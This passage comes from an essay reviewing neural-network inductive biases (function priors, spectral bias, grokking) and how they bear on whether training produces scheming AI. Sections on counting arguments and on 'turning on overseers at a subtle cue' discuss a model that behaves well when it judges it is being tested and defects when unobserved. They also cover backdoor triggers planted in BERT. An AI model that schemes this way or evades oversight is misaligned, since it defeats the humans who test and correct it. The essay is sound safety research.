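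Mingard, Rees and their co-authors estimate that even in the network with the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. That network still failed because there are so many complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^−K, the growth and the bias cancel, and random weights are about equally likely to produce any level of complexity. The network with a standard deviation of 1 came close to this.

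If the probabilities instead fall only half as fast, as 2^(−K/2), the combined probability of all functions with complexity K grows as 2^(K/2). Functions with complexity 60 are then together about a million (2^20) times as likely as functions with complexity 20, although each one is about a million times less likely than each of the simpler ones. So the number of functions matters for predicting what a network will do, but only when each function is weighted by its probability.

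Widening the weights might also have disrupted training in some other way. The researchers addressed much of this concern by combining each network's prior with a measure of how well functions of each complexity fit the training data. This calculation reproduced the main trends in what the two trained networks learned.

Averaged over all 2^128 possible targets, the two networks and the unbiased learner would do equally badly. The bias therefore helps only because the problems people care about have patterns.

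### Does gradient descent follow the prior?

P(f) is informative about real systems only if gradient descent roughly preserves it. We can state what that would mean exactly. Imagine drawing random weights over and over and throwing away every network that gets a training example wrong. Among the networks that remain, a function f that fits the training set S has probability

P(f | S) = P(f)/P(S),

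where P(S) is the combined prior probability of all the functions that fit. This is the Bayesian posterior. If f was a thousand times as likely as g before training and both fit the data, f is still a thousand times as likely afterwards. Gradient descent could in principle find f and g in any ratio at all.

Valle Pérez and colleagues made a first comparison on the seven-input network, training it on 118 of the 128 input combinations. This left ten outputs open, so 1,024 functions fit the training data. Two variants of gradient descent found individual functions about as often as the Bayesian calculation predicted, with some scatter. The agreement was much worse when the calculation assumed a narrower spread of weights, so the result depended partly on the spread the researchers chose.

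Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) ran the comparison on a larger scale in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard version of gradient descent and estimates each adjustment from a small batch of examples. They typically trained between 10^4 and 10^6 networks per experiment to sort images, film reviews or radar signals into two classes. They treated the labels a network gave to a set of test examples as its function, counted how often each function appeared, and compared these counts with a Bayesian estimate from a Gaussian process. The two agreed well for several architectures and variants of SGD, even though the Bayesian probabilities ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Changing the batch size or the optimizer had small but measurable effects.

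This is good evidence that the prior is the main thing that separates plausible functions from hopeless ones. It is weaker evidence about how the prior ranks functions with similar probabilities. An error by a factor of ten hardly shows on a scale of hundreds of orders of magnitude, but people deciding whether to deploy a system would care a great deal whether its chance of a dangerous flaw was 2% or 20%. Two networks also count as the same function here if they give the same labels to the test examples, even if they would differ on other inputs.

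Recent work has given gradient descent a larger role. Some researchers drew weights at random until a network fit its training data, and found that it predicted worse than a trained network. Others, using different methods, found little difference. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the first group had used at most 32 training examples and the second far more. They studied training sets of intermediate size, using small image classifiers whose weights can only be −1 or 1. Drawing weights at random until one setting fits hundreds of images would take far too long, so they used a random walk that is less likely to return to accuracies it has already visited often. This let them estimate how many weight settings reach a given accuracy, even when very few do.

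In their simplest network, trained on handwritten digits, the accuracy on new images was as follows:

| Training images | Typical random network that fits | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

Both kinds of network classify every training image correctly, so the gap comes entirely from which of the functions that fit the data they compute. In most cases the gap shrank as the training set grew, though in a deeper network it rose from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. Even in the last row of the table, the random network makes more than twice as many errors as the trained one. Gradient descent evidently has biases beyond those in P(f), at least in networks like these, which are much smaller and cruder than commercial ones.

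Some of these extra preferences may also be for simplicity. Developers often add a penalty on large weights to the training error, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that this penalty very strongly favors functions that short programs can compute.

### Transformers

Language models are built on the transformer, an architecture in which each position in a text can use information from the other positions. Transformers also have a function prior. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about this prior for strings of 0s and 1s of any length.

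The sensitivity of a Boolean function at a given string is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. Parity, which asks whether the number of 1s is even, has the highest possible sensitivity, since flipping any bit changes the answer. Majority, which asks whether there are more 1s than 0s, has zero sensitivity at most strings, because a single flip can change the answer only when the numbers of 1s and 0s are nearly equal.

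The theorem concerns a transformer with L layers and D numbers at each position, whose weights are drawn at random. With probability 1, once the strings are long enough, the function it computes has zero sensitivity on at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) strings of length N. If D is 65 and L is 4, for example, this is at least N³ strings. Parity has no such strings, so a transformer with random weights almost surely doesn't compute it on long strings. A function picked by flipping a coin for each string would have only about a 63% chance of having even one string with zero sensitivity, so the result doesn't arise simply because low-sensitivity functions are more numerous.

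The low-sensitivity bias remained after training. In experiments, transformers learned majority and failed to learn parity. They also learned to report the first bit of a string. Flipping that bit always changes the answer, so the theorem rules this out for sufficiently long strings. Kövér and colleagues acknowledge that their results are asymptotic, so the results may apply only to strings longer than any used in practice.

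A strong bias can also stop a network from learning something true. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes how researchers used the extreme simplicity bias of transformers to construct noisy data sets that transformers fail to learn from. These results all concern short logical rules, and none of the experiments estimates P(f) for a language model, but the results make it unlikely that only older architectures have a simplicity bias.

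### The argument that training will produce schemers

In the report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the reasons for expecting scheming, or good behaviour in training that serves some other goal. One of them is a counting argument that runs as follows:

1. A system that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward.
2. A schemer can earn high reward with almost any goal that extends beyond the current episode, which is the stretch of activity that the reward covers. Whatever it wants in the long run, behaving well now helps it get there.
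3. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject this argument in the AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* by applying the same reasoning to a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000, or about 10^430,100,828, functions from problems to answers. In an experiment they cite, the network trained on 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 of the functions get all 992 right, because any combination of answers to the other problems is allowed.

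A typical function among these would answer only about 5,000 of the remaining problems correctly, or one in 19,999. Belrose and Pope found that the share of functions that would get more than half right was too small for standard software to compute. A rough calculation with logarithms puts it at one in 10^185,000,000. Counting therefore predicts that the network will fail on new problems, but in practice networks learn to add.

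Other researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on their training data and badly on new data. They found such networks close, in weight space, to the good ones that ordinary training reaches. Gradient descent rarely ends up at these bad functions, but a defender of counting can't explain that by supposing that networks are unable to represent them.

### What to count

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome equal probability when we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a blog post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which a "random" line across a circle has no definite meaning until we specify how to produce it. We draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw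 a random straight line across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we pick its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a random radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random from the whole disk.

Alexander Turner, who proved the theorems about swapped rewards, thinks proponents of the scheming argument count functions when they should consider how much of weight space leads to each function. The Boolean experiments support this, because counting treats all 2^128 functions equally even though some take up vastly more weight space than others.

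Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has made counting arguments for scheming, accepts that counting functions doesn't work but replies that his arguments were always about weights or programs. A straight line can be written as a very short program. Many programs of a given length therefore compute that line, because the remaining space can be filled with comments and unused code. Far fewer compute a curve that memorizes each data point, since storing the points leaves little room for filler. Counting programs thus predicts that networks will learn to generalize, which they do.

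Critics answered that Hubinger had once described a certain kind of well-behaved model as having essentially one member, which makes no sense when counting weight settings. In the network with two layers of 40 units, reordering the units in each layer, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged. If the units all differ, reordering alone gives about 10^95 weight settings for the same function. Hubinger said that he had been simplifying for a talk. Reordering multiplies the number of settings by about the same factor for nearly every function, so it doesn't favour either side. How much the weights can vary without changing the behaviour matters more, but neither side has measured that for schemers.

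Hubinger's correction weakens the comparison with addition. Each of the 992 training answers takes about 14.3 bits, so a table of them takes about 14,000, while the rule for adding numbers takes far fewer. A simplicity bias therefore favours learning to add over memorizing the answers. A schemer, however, doesn't need to memorize its training examples. It can follow a short general rule, such as "work out what the trainers want and do it for now", which also covers situations it has never seen. Networks' success at addition shows that training avoids long lists of special cases, but not that it avoids hidden motives.

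Belrose and Pope have another objection that doesn't depend on arithmetic. They think people who count goals imagine a network with a separate "goal slot", into which training could put almost anything without changing the rest of the network. If the goal in the slot explained the behaviour, it might make sense to spread probability evenly over goals rather than behaviours. Belrose and Pope think a goal is a convenient description of how a system behaves, and that a separate slot would be wasteful because the network could no longer specialize. The agents in the coin and maze games fit their picture better than the goal-slot picture, but a system that plans explicitly might have something closer to a slot.

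### Carlsmith's looser argument, and simple goals

Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. The argument is that there seem to be many ways for a system to end up as a schemer and still get high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight as a possibility unless we have reason to think that training avoids it. He admits that this isn't especially principled. Belrose and Pope reply that people once had the same intuition about networks memorizing their training data, and that it was wrong.

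That reply shows that the intuition is unreliable, but they also suggest that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming can't by itself justify such a low number. They mention some positive reasons for a low probability, including networks' tendency to learn slowly varying functions, but only briefly.

Carlsmith also considers an argument from simplicity. Almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, so training could produce a model with the simplest one, whereas a well-behaved system's goal has to match what the developers want. Carlsmith doubts that this advantage is large. A capable model needs to understand honesty and helpfulness whether or not it values them, so the only extra complexity is in directing its behaviour towards one concept instead of another. If a model has 2^50 concepts that could become goals, 50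 bits are enough to specify any one of them. If each bit takes one weight, a well-behaved system needs at most about 50 more weights than the simplest schemer, which is one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion weights.

Whether 50 bits is a small amount depends on why training favours simplicity. If simple goals help only because they free up weights for other uses, then saving 50 weights out of a trillion hardly matters. But if the probability of a function falls as 2^−K, as in the Boolean networks, then 50 extra bits make a function 2^50, or about 10^15, times less likely, whatever the size of the model. A 50-bit difference could then determine which goal the model learns.

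The calculation could also count against schemers. Carlsmith points out that a schemer has to reason about when to cooperate and when to defect, which may need extra weights. A very strong preference for simple goals would also predict schemers with strange aims, such as maximizing the amount of hydrogen, even if training had nothing to do with it. Carlsmith is sceptical of that prediction. If concepts that are prominent in training are easier to turn into goals, then honesty and helpfulness should be easier to turn into goals too.

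One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin", because a simple specification leaves more bits free to take any value. This is mathematically correct and explains why P(f) can't settle the dispute for either side. The Boolean experiments refute any argument that assumes all functions are equally probable. To get from there to a probability of scheming, we would need to know how much of the weight space that training can reach leads to schemers and how much leads to honest systems, and we can't determine either from a list of 128 outputs.

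The dispute continued in the comments on the 2026 post, where one commenter argued that friendly systems would be a tiny fraction of all the enormous networks intelligent enough to be dangerous. The post's author replied by analogy that most conceivable DNA sequences for an animal at least as clever as a mouse would produce something without legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. Both accept that counting provides some evidence, but the author thinks it provides less the further the count is from how developers train a system.

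Fine-tuning a language model starts from a pretrained network, so the relevant prior is the one around that network's weights, not the one over random weights. Rules that would be complicated for a random network, such as "be honest even when it puts you at a disadvantage" or "pretend to be honest", may each need only a small change in a network that already represents honesty.

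## Frequency bias and correlated outputs in wide networks

The Boolean experiments measured a function's simplicity by the length of its description. A function can also be simple because its output changes slowly as its input changes, and networks are biased towards such functions too. This bias is more directly relevant to values, because a system whose values change slowly across outcomes will value similar outcomes alike.

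### Fitting sums of sine waves

Two groups independently reported frequency bias, also called spectral bias, in 2018. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues added up ten sine waves that completed 5, 10, 15, ..., 50 cycles between 0 and 1. They trained a network on 200 evenly spaced points of the resulting curve. The network had six layers of 256 ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Every 100 steps, they measured how much of each wave the network's output contained.

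On average over ten runs, the network learned the slow waves first. In a second version, the height of the waves rose from 0.1 for the slowest to 1 for the fastest. The network still learned the slow waves first, even though the fastest wave now contributed 100 times as much to the squared error as the slowest. The researchers also nudged the weights of trained networks in random directions. This damaged the fast waves much more than the slow ones, which suggests that the weight settings that produce fast waves occupy only a small part of weight space.

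The other group, Xu, Zhang and Xiao, named the effect the Frequency Principle in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* (2018). In a follow-up, *Frequency Principle* (2019), Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 8,000 units on 201 points of sin x + sin 3x + sin 5x. The network learned the three waves in order from lowest frequency to highest.

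The follow-up also tested networks that classify images. Frequency here means how fast the correct label changes as the pixels change, not how much fine detail an image contains. To isolate the low-frequency part of the labels, the researchers averaged each image's label with those of similar images. The networks' error on this part fell much faster than their error on the remainder.

Later work has both extended and limited these older findings. *FreIE* (2025) found frequency bias in nearly all the time-series models it tested. But *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) found none in shallow networks that use a triangular "hat" activation function instead of ReLU, so the bias depends on design choices.

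Language models show a similar bias, although text has no obvious frequencies. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) made copies of a text data set that preserved only the interactions among up to a chosen number of tokens (fragments of text). Transformers stopped improving on interactions among few tokens while still learning those among many.

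### Why the slow waves come first

The usual explanation uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output at another. In very wide networks, this kernel hardly changes during training, which makes learning easy to analyse.

Suppose there are only two training inputs. A step that raises the output at either one by 1 unit also raises it at the other by 0.9, because the inputs are similar. We can split the errors at the two inputs into a shared part, which is the same at both, and a difference, which has opposite signs. Training on both inputs corrects the shared part at a rate of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, because the two effects add, and the difference at a rate of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, because they nearly cancel. By the time the difference has shrunk by 10%, the shared part has shrunk by about 86%.

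The numbers 1.9 and 0.1 are the eigenvalues of this small kernel. A kernel over many inputs has many such patterns of error, each with its own eigenvalue. *Spectral methods* (2026) describes how networks learn the patterns with large eigenvalues quickly and those with small eigenvalues slowly. Low-frequency waves have large eigenvalues because they give neighbouring inputs nearly the same output. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that mathematicians proved this in 2019 for wide two-layer networks with evenly spread inputs, and later extended the proof to unevenly spread inputs.

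Rahaman and his co-authors had a different explanation. A network needs large weights to produce a steep function, and weights grow only gradually during training, so the network learns high-frequency components later. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems that cover networks with many layers and most kinds of unit. The explanations are compatible, and both probably contribute.

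### Correlated values in a random network

We can check whether a network with random weights would satisfy Gallow's independence condition. Suppose the network takes a list of numbers describing an outcome and outputs a single number, the outcome's value. It has one very wide hidden layer of ReLU units and no bias terms (added constants, unrelated to inductive bias). We draw every weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero.

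The output is a sum of independent contributions, one from each hidden unit, so with enough units the central limit theorem makes the network a Gaussian process. The process's covariance function is also called its kernel.

Take two inputs of equal length with an angle t between them. A hidden unit's weights point in a random direction, and the unit responds to an input only if that direction is within 90 degrees of it. The unit therefore responds to both inputs for a fraction (π − t)/(2π) of all directions. If we average the product of its two responses and divide by the average for identical inputs, we get the correlation between the two outputs:

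(sin t + (π − t) cos t)/π, with t in radians.

At 60 degrees, for example, this is (0.866 + 2.094 × 0.5)/3.142, or 0.61. Suppose testers learn that the value of one outcome is one standard deviation, σ, above average. Their expectation for the second outcome rises by the correlation times σ, and their uncertainty about it shrinks:

| Angle between the two outcomes | Correlation | Remaining uncertainty about the second value | Chance that the second value is above average |
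|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | none | 100% |
| 30° | 0.88 | 0.47σ | 97% |
| 60° | 0.61 | 0.79σ | 78% |
| 90° | 0.32 | 0.95σ | 63% |
| 120° | 0.11 | 0.99σ | 54% |
| 180° | 0 | σ | 50% |
| Any angle above 0°, under independent assignment | 0 | σ | 50% |

Further observations strengthen the effect. If two tested outcomes lie 60 degrees to either side of a third, and both are one σ above average, the chance that the third is above average rises from 78% to 97%.

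We can also use the formula to calculate how slowly a random function varies. If the inputs lie evenly around a circle, a constant accounts for 41% of the output's average squared size, a one-cycle wave for 50%, a two-cycle wave for 9%, and a four-cycle wave for less than 0.4%. Without added constants, this network can't produce waves with three, five or seven cycles. If training adjusted only the weights leading to the output, this kernel would also be the tangent kernel, up to a constant factor, and the network would learn the two-cycle wave 25 times as fast as the four-cycle one.

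So independence fails for such a network. Exchangeability generally fails too, because the correlation depends on the angle. An important exception would be a system that represented every outcome by its own unrelated direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Two unrelated directions in such a space are almost always nearly at right angles, so all the correlations would be close to 0.32, the values would be very nearly exchangeable, and the counting arguments about shutdown would still hold.

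The calculation also assumes that a single output scores every outcome. If the network instead had separate outputs for honesty and safety, each with its own random weights from the shared hidden layer, the two outputs would be independent in the limit of infinite width, even for the same input. A wide random network therefore gives us reason to expect that a system that values honesty in one case will value it in similar cases, but no reason to expect that it will also value safety, unless both values depend on the same score.

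### Parity, a short rule that networks find hard

Many functions with short descriptions also vary slowly. Parity has a short description, but flipping any single input changes its output. For seven inputs, we can write out all 128 outputs by starting with a 1 and then, seven times, appending a copy of the whole list with the 0s and 1s swapped.

Parity is almost the opposite of what a wide random network tends to compute. If we write the input bits as −1 and 1, two seven-bit strings that differ in one bit are 44 degrees apart. Their outputs in the random ReLU network have a correlation of 0.76 and the same sign about 78% of the time. Parity differs between the two strings in all 448 such pairs.

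Xu and colleagues trained a network on the parity of ten inputs, using 200 of the 1,024 possible strings. The Fourier transform of the network's output was wrong at almost all frequencies. They attribute this to aliasing, the effect that makes a fast wheel seem to turn slowly on film. A small sample of a rapidly varying function contains low-frequency patterns that the whole function lacks, and the network learns those patterns first.

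The difficulty depends on the architecture and the data as well as the function. Hahn and Rofin (2024) note in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a memory, learn parity easily and still compute it correctly on longer strings. *Sometimes less is more* cites a proof that networks trained by gradient descent can learn parities when some input strings are more common than others.

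Transformers can represent parity too, but only with weights that are extremely sensitive to small changes. Hahn and Rofin proved that if a sufficiently wide transformer computes parity with outputs of −1 and 1, a tiny random change to its weights alters its outputs on long enough strings. The average squared change in output is at least about 1, the same as if every output were replaced with 0. Gradient descent is unlikely to find such an isolated solution.

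This fragility disappears if the transformer has a scratchpad for intermediate results. After each symbol, it can record whether the count so far is odd or even. Each new entry depends only on the previous entry and the next symbol, so each step is easy, even though computing the whole function in one step is very hard.

Frequency bias can also make a network miss a rule it could otherwise learn. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studied transformers trained on inputs with random errors. The rule that best predicts the output from noisy inputs is often less sensitive to changes in the input than the true rule, and the transformers typically failed to learn the true rule. If a rule about honesty had a narrow exception and the training conversations were noisy, a transformer might well learn the rule without the exception.

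### Similarity inside a trained network

All of these results depend on which inputs count as similar. Rahaman et al. tested this by placing training points along a closed curve, either a circle or a flower shape. The target was a sum of waves that completed between 20 and 200 cycles in one trip around the curve. On the circle, the network had the usual trouble learning fast waves. It learned them more easily as the researchers added petals to the curve.

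The petals helped because they made the coordinates of the points rise and fall along the curve. The network could then produce a fast wave along the curve from a much more slowly varying function of the coordinates. In the extreme case, one coordinate already is the target wave, and the network only has to copy it, which is about as slowly varying as a useful function can be.

Each layer of a deep network takes the previous layer's output as its input, so a function that changes abruptly with the words of a message can change slowly with the numbers in a later layer. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) suggests that transformers owe some of their flexibility to this. Their first layer looks up a list of numbers for each token. This lookup can be as irregular as training requires, while the later layers are biased towards simple functions of the result. The paper cites an experiment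 in which a transformer learned complex tasks even though researchers trained little more than this lookup and left the other weights random.

Suppose a network represents two outcomes as (10, 1) and (10, −1). The first number stands for everything they share, and the second for the one way they differ, such as whether a patient takes the prescribed dose or ten times that dose. The two vectors are 11 degrees apart, so a random ReLU layer on top of them would give values with a correlation of 0.98. If training multiplies the second number by 10, the angle becomes 90 degrees and the correlation falls to 0.32. If training multiplies it by 100 instead, the angle is 169 degrees and the correlation is below 0.001. Testers who know the value of one outcome could then infer almost nothing about the value of the other, which they could have predicted almost exactly before training, even though the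 outcomes haven't changed.

How people group values is therefore an unreliable guide to which values a network will learn together. Two kinds of honesty could be far apart in the network, and honesty could be close to something people consider unrelated, such as a formal tone. This fits the fine-tuning experiments by Liu and his colleagues, in which internal similarity predicted spillover much better than similar wording did.

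Wide-network theory is of limited use for understanding language models. In the infinite-width limit of the tangent kernel, the hidden layers hardly change during training, so the random initial weights determine the angles between inputs. Useful language models learn their representations, so researchers have to measure the angles after training.

### Turning on overseers at a subtle cue

In their essay for the AI Optimists blog, Belrose and Pope argue from frequency bias that training should tend to avoid schemers. Networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change, but a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues indicate that it is no longer in a test and could escape.

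One problem with this argument is that language models often change their output dramatically in response to small cues, and they need to do so to be useful. For example, changing "French" to "German" in a translation request changes nearly every word of the reply.

A rule that changes its answer only in rare cases is also smooth by the measure used for transformers, which is the number of single-bit flips that change the answer, averaged over all strings. For a rule that gives 0 unless ten particular bits are all 1, this average is 20/1,024, or about 0.02, compared with 100 for parity on 100 bits. A system that behaves well except in one rare situation computes nearly the same function as one that always behaves well, even if the exception is abrupt.

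A defender of the argument could reply that subtle cues are harder to learn than ten fixed bits, since a schemer has to combine many weak signs that it is unobserved. But a network might combine them into one internal feature, a number that rises steadily from "certainly a test" to "certainly not a test". Bad conduct could then increase gradually with that number. The later layers would easily learn this gradual function of the feature, even though the switch would be sudden as a function of the text.

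The earlier layers have to compute the feature from the text, and a network wouldn't normally learn to do this just to support a switch that was never rewarded in training. For language models, though, predicting what people write requires some information about who is present and what they can see, so pretraining may well supply most of the feature before the model is trained to behave well.

Experiments on backdoors provide some direct evidence. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker trains into a model and can set off with a chosen trigger. In *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive. Some training reviews contained a trigger, either a nonsense word such as "cf" or a short sentence about watching a 3D film,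 and these reviews always had the label the attacker wanted.

The model learned the response to the trigger faster than it learned the ordinary task. The high-frequency share of the triggered response was typically about a hundredth of the ordinary response's share. *ProtegoFed* (2026) describes the triggered response as a many-to-one mapping, in which many different reviews lead to the same answer, and such a mapping varies very little. Wu and his co-authors analysed reviews with and without the trigger separately, so their frequency measurements leave out the change in output when the trigger is added. The model still learned to make that change, so frequency bias evidently didn't prevent it.

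However, these models saw many examples of the triggered response, and an ordinary developer would not reward a model for turning on its overseers. If all the training examples come from situations that the model represents as supervised, then "behave well everywhere" and "behave well when supervised" both fit the data. The first varies more slowly because it doesn't depend on supervision. I think Belrose and Pope's argument holds only in part. Frequency bias gives some reason to expect good conduct to carry over to unsupervised situations, but it doesn't make a switch in behavior hard to learn.

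The strength of that reason depends on the angle between the model's representations of the two kinds of situation. If the model represents supervised and unsupervised situations as vectors like (10, 1) and (10, −1), good conduct in one is strong evidence of good conduct in the other. If training has made the difference between the vectors a hundred times larger, good conduct in one is hardly any evidence about the other. A developer could unintentionally increase the angle by training a model to recognise tests, or by rewarding different conduct in tests and in ordinary use.

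Frequency bias may also matter less for models that reason in writing before they act. A model with a scratchpad can write "this doesn't look like a test" in one step and decide what to do about it in the next. Neither step has to be a sensitive function of the whole conversation, just as a transformer that keeps a running count doesn't have to compute parity all at once. Reasoning in written steps may also weaken Belrose and Pope's related argument that scheming needs chains of if-then reasoning, which would be hard to fit into effectively shallow networks.

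## Grokking in modular addition

Which inputs a network treats as alike can change late in training. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and much later, often abruptly, starts to answer new ones correctly. If something similar happens to values, a system could start with many separate tendencies and end up with one principle that connects them.

### The original discovery

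In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. A network trained on half of the table got nearly all of those entries right within 1,000 steps. It showed little sign of generalizing to the other half before step 100,000, and took about a million steps to get nearly all of that half right.

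The network received each number as a separate symbol, so at the start 5 was no more similar to 6 than to 90. A wide random network relies on similarity between inputs to generalize. These inputs had little of it, so the network had to learn which numbers belong near each other.

### The rule inside the network

A year later, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network had learned, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where 100 + 50 = 37, using 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers, or about 3,830. They used strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set), the network got almost all of the other pairs right too.

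One way to do this task is to store every answer separately. The full table takes about 87,000 bits, and, as under independent assignment, knowing 3,830 entries is no help with the other 8,939. The alternative is a single rule that determines all 12,769 answers. The network eventually found one that uses trigonometry:

1. It turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes k × a/113 of a full turn, which the network represents by a sine and a cosine.
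2. It adds the two angles using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Full turns make no difference to an angle, so the wrapping around happens automatically.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. This is 1, the highest possible value, when c is correct.

One frequency isn't enough to separate the answers clearly. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 and added up the results. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by 8 scores about 1.4.

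To check this account, the researchers deleted frequencies from the network's output. Deleting any of the five made it much worse, while deleting everything else slightly improved it. They then used the same deletions on earlier versions of the network and found three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Inside the network | Visible in its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | It stores the training answers and doesn't use the five frequencies | Training pairs right, others wrong |
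| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | The trigonometric rule gradually takes over on the training pairs | Almost no change |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Weight decay removes the stored answers | Sudden improvement on the other pairs |

So the rule formed gradually, and the sudden improvement came only once the stored answers stopped interfering with the rule. For 8,000 epochs, testers who looked only at the network's answers would have seen almost no change. Looking inside the network would have helped only if they knew what to look for. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers usually derive measures of internal progress from the finished mechanism, then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

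### Why the rule replaces the table

The rule has a much shorter description than the table, but a general preference for simple functions doesn't explain why the network memorized first. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation based on the size of the weights each method needs. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so training favours whichever circuit (a part of the network that performs one calculation) produces confident answers with the smallest weights.

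The weight decay penalty for memorizing grows with each training example, while the penalty for the rule stays the same. Suppose that memorizing adds 1 unit of penalty per example and the rule has a fixed penalty of 1,000 units. Memorizing then has the lower penalty with 500 examples, and the rule has the lower penalty with 3,830. The two are equal at 1,000 examples, which is the critical dataset size. Stronger weight decay multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so it doesn't change the critical size. Generalization is delayed because the network learns the rule more slowly than it memorizes the examples.

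In experiments on addition modulo 113, networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorize, needed larger weights as the number of examples grew, but networks that used the addition rule did not.

The theory also made a new prediction: if a network that has learned the rule continues training on too few examples, memorizing becomes the more efficient method again. Varma and his co-authors trained networks on the whole table until they made no errors, then continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below a threshold size, accuracy on the removed pairs fell to nearly zero. They call this drop ungrokking, and it is striking because every remaining example still agreed with the rule. The threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried.

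Near the threshold, a network might end up with a mixture of the two methods. Of 200 networks trained on sets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least six settled at partial accuracy, such as 83%.

### Causes other than weight decay

Varma and colleagues knew their explanation was incomplete, because networks sometimes grok without weight decay. Power and colleagues, for example, used none in their million-step run. Researchers have since found several other causes of grokking.

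Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that after a network has memorized its examples, gradient descent mostly scales up all its outputs, which reduces the measured error without changing any answers. Eventually the outputs differ so much that the computer rounds the error to exactly zero, and learning stops. When they replaced the function that turns outputs into probabilities with one that grows less steeply, networks grokked addition modulo 113 without weight decay, even though their weights grew. Removing the part of each training step that only scales the outputs eliminated most of the delay.

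The choice of penalty matters less than the efficiency theory might suggest. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), networks trained with a penalty on the weights' absolute values grokked modular addition even though the sum of the squared weights, the usual measure of their total size, increased.

Grokking can also happen because a useful signal is weak. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a model with one faint input that always reveals the right answer and hundreds of irrelevant inputs that happen to partly match the training answers. The model fits the irrelevant inputs quickly but learns the faint one slowly. It can grok without weight decay, and too much weight decay stops it from reaching high accuracy.

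Weight decay is still important in the standard experiments. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight weight decay strengths for arithmetic modulo 97. No run grokked at strengths of 0.01 or less, all did from 0.1 to 1, three of ten did at 2, and none did at 5. Raising the strength from 0.1 to 1 cut the average time to grok from 12,700 steps to 2,100.

These results make grokking look less like a general law of learning. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced it on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on arithmetic. In *To Grok Grokking* (2026), Xu, Vardi and Safran proved that it occurs even in a form of linear regression, and concluded that it results from specific training conditions. The claim that a model's values would also change after a delay therefore needs its own evidence.

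### Grokking in language models

Language models usually see most of their pretraining text only about once, so they have less opportunity to memorize it before they generalize. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) nevertheless looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a text as memorized once the model's error on it became low and stayed low. The model memorized different groups of text at different times, and its performance on related test questions improved later, with longer delays for harder material.

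OLMoE sends each input through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Over time, different texts took increasingly similar routes through the experts, which suggests that the model was replacing separate ways of processing them with shared ones.

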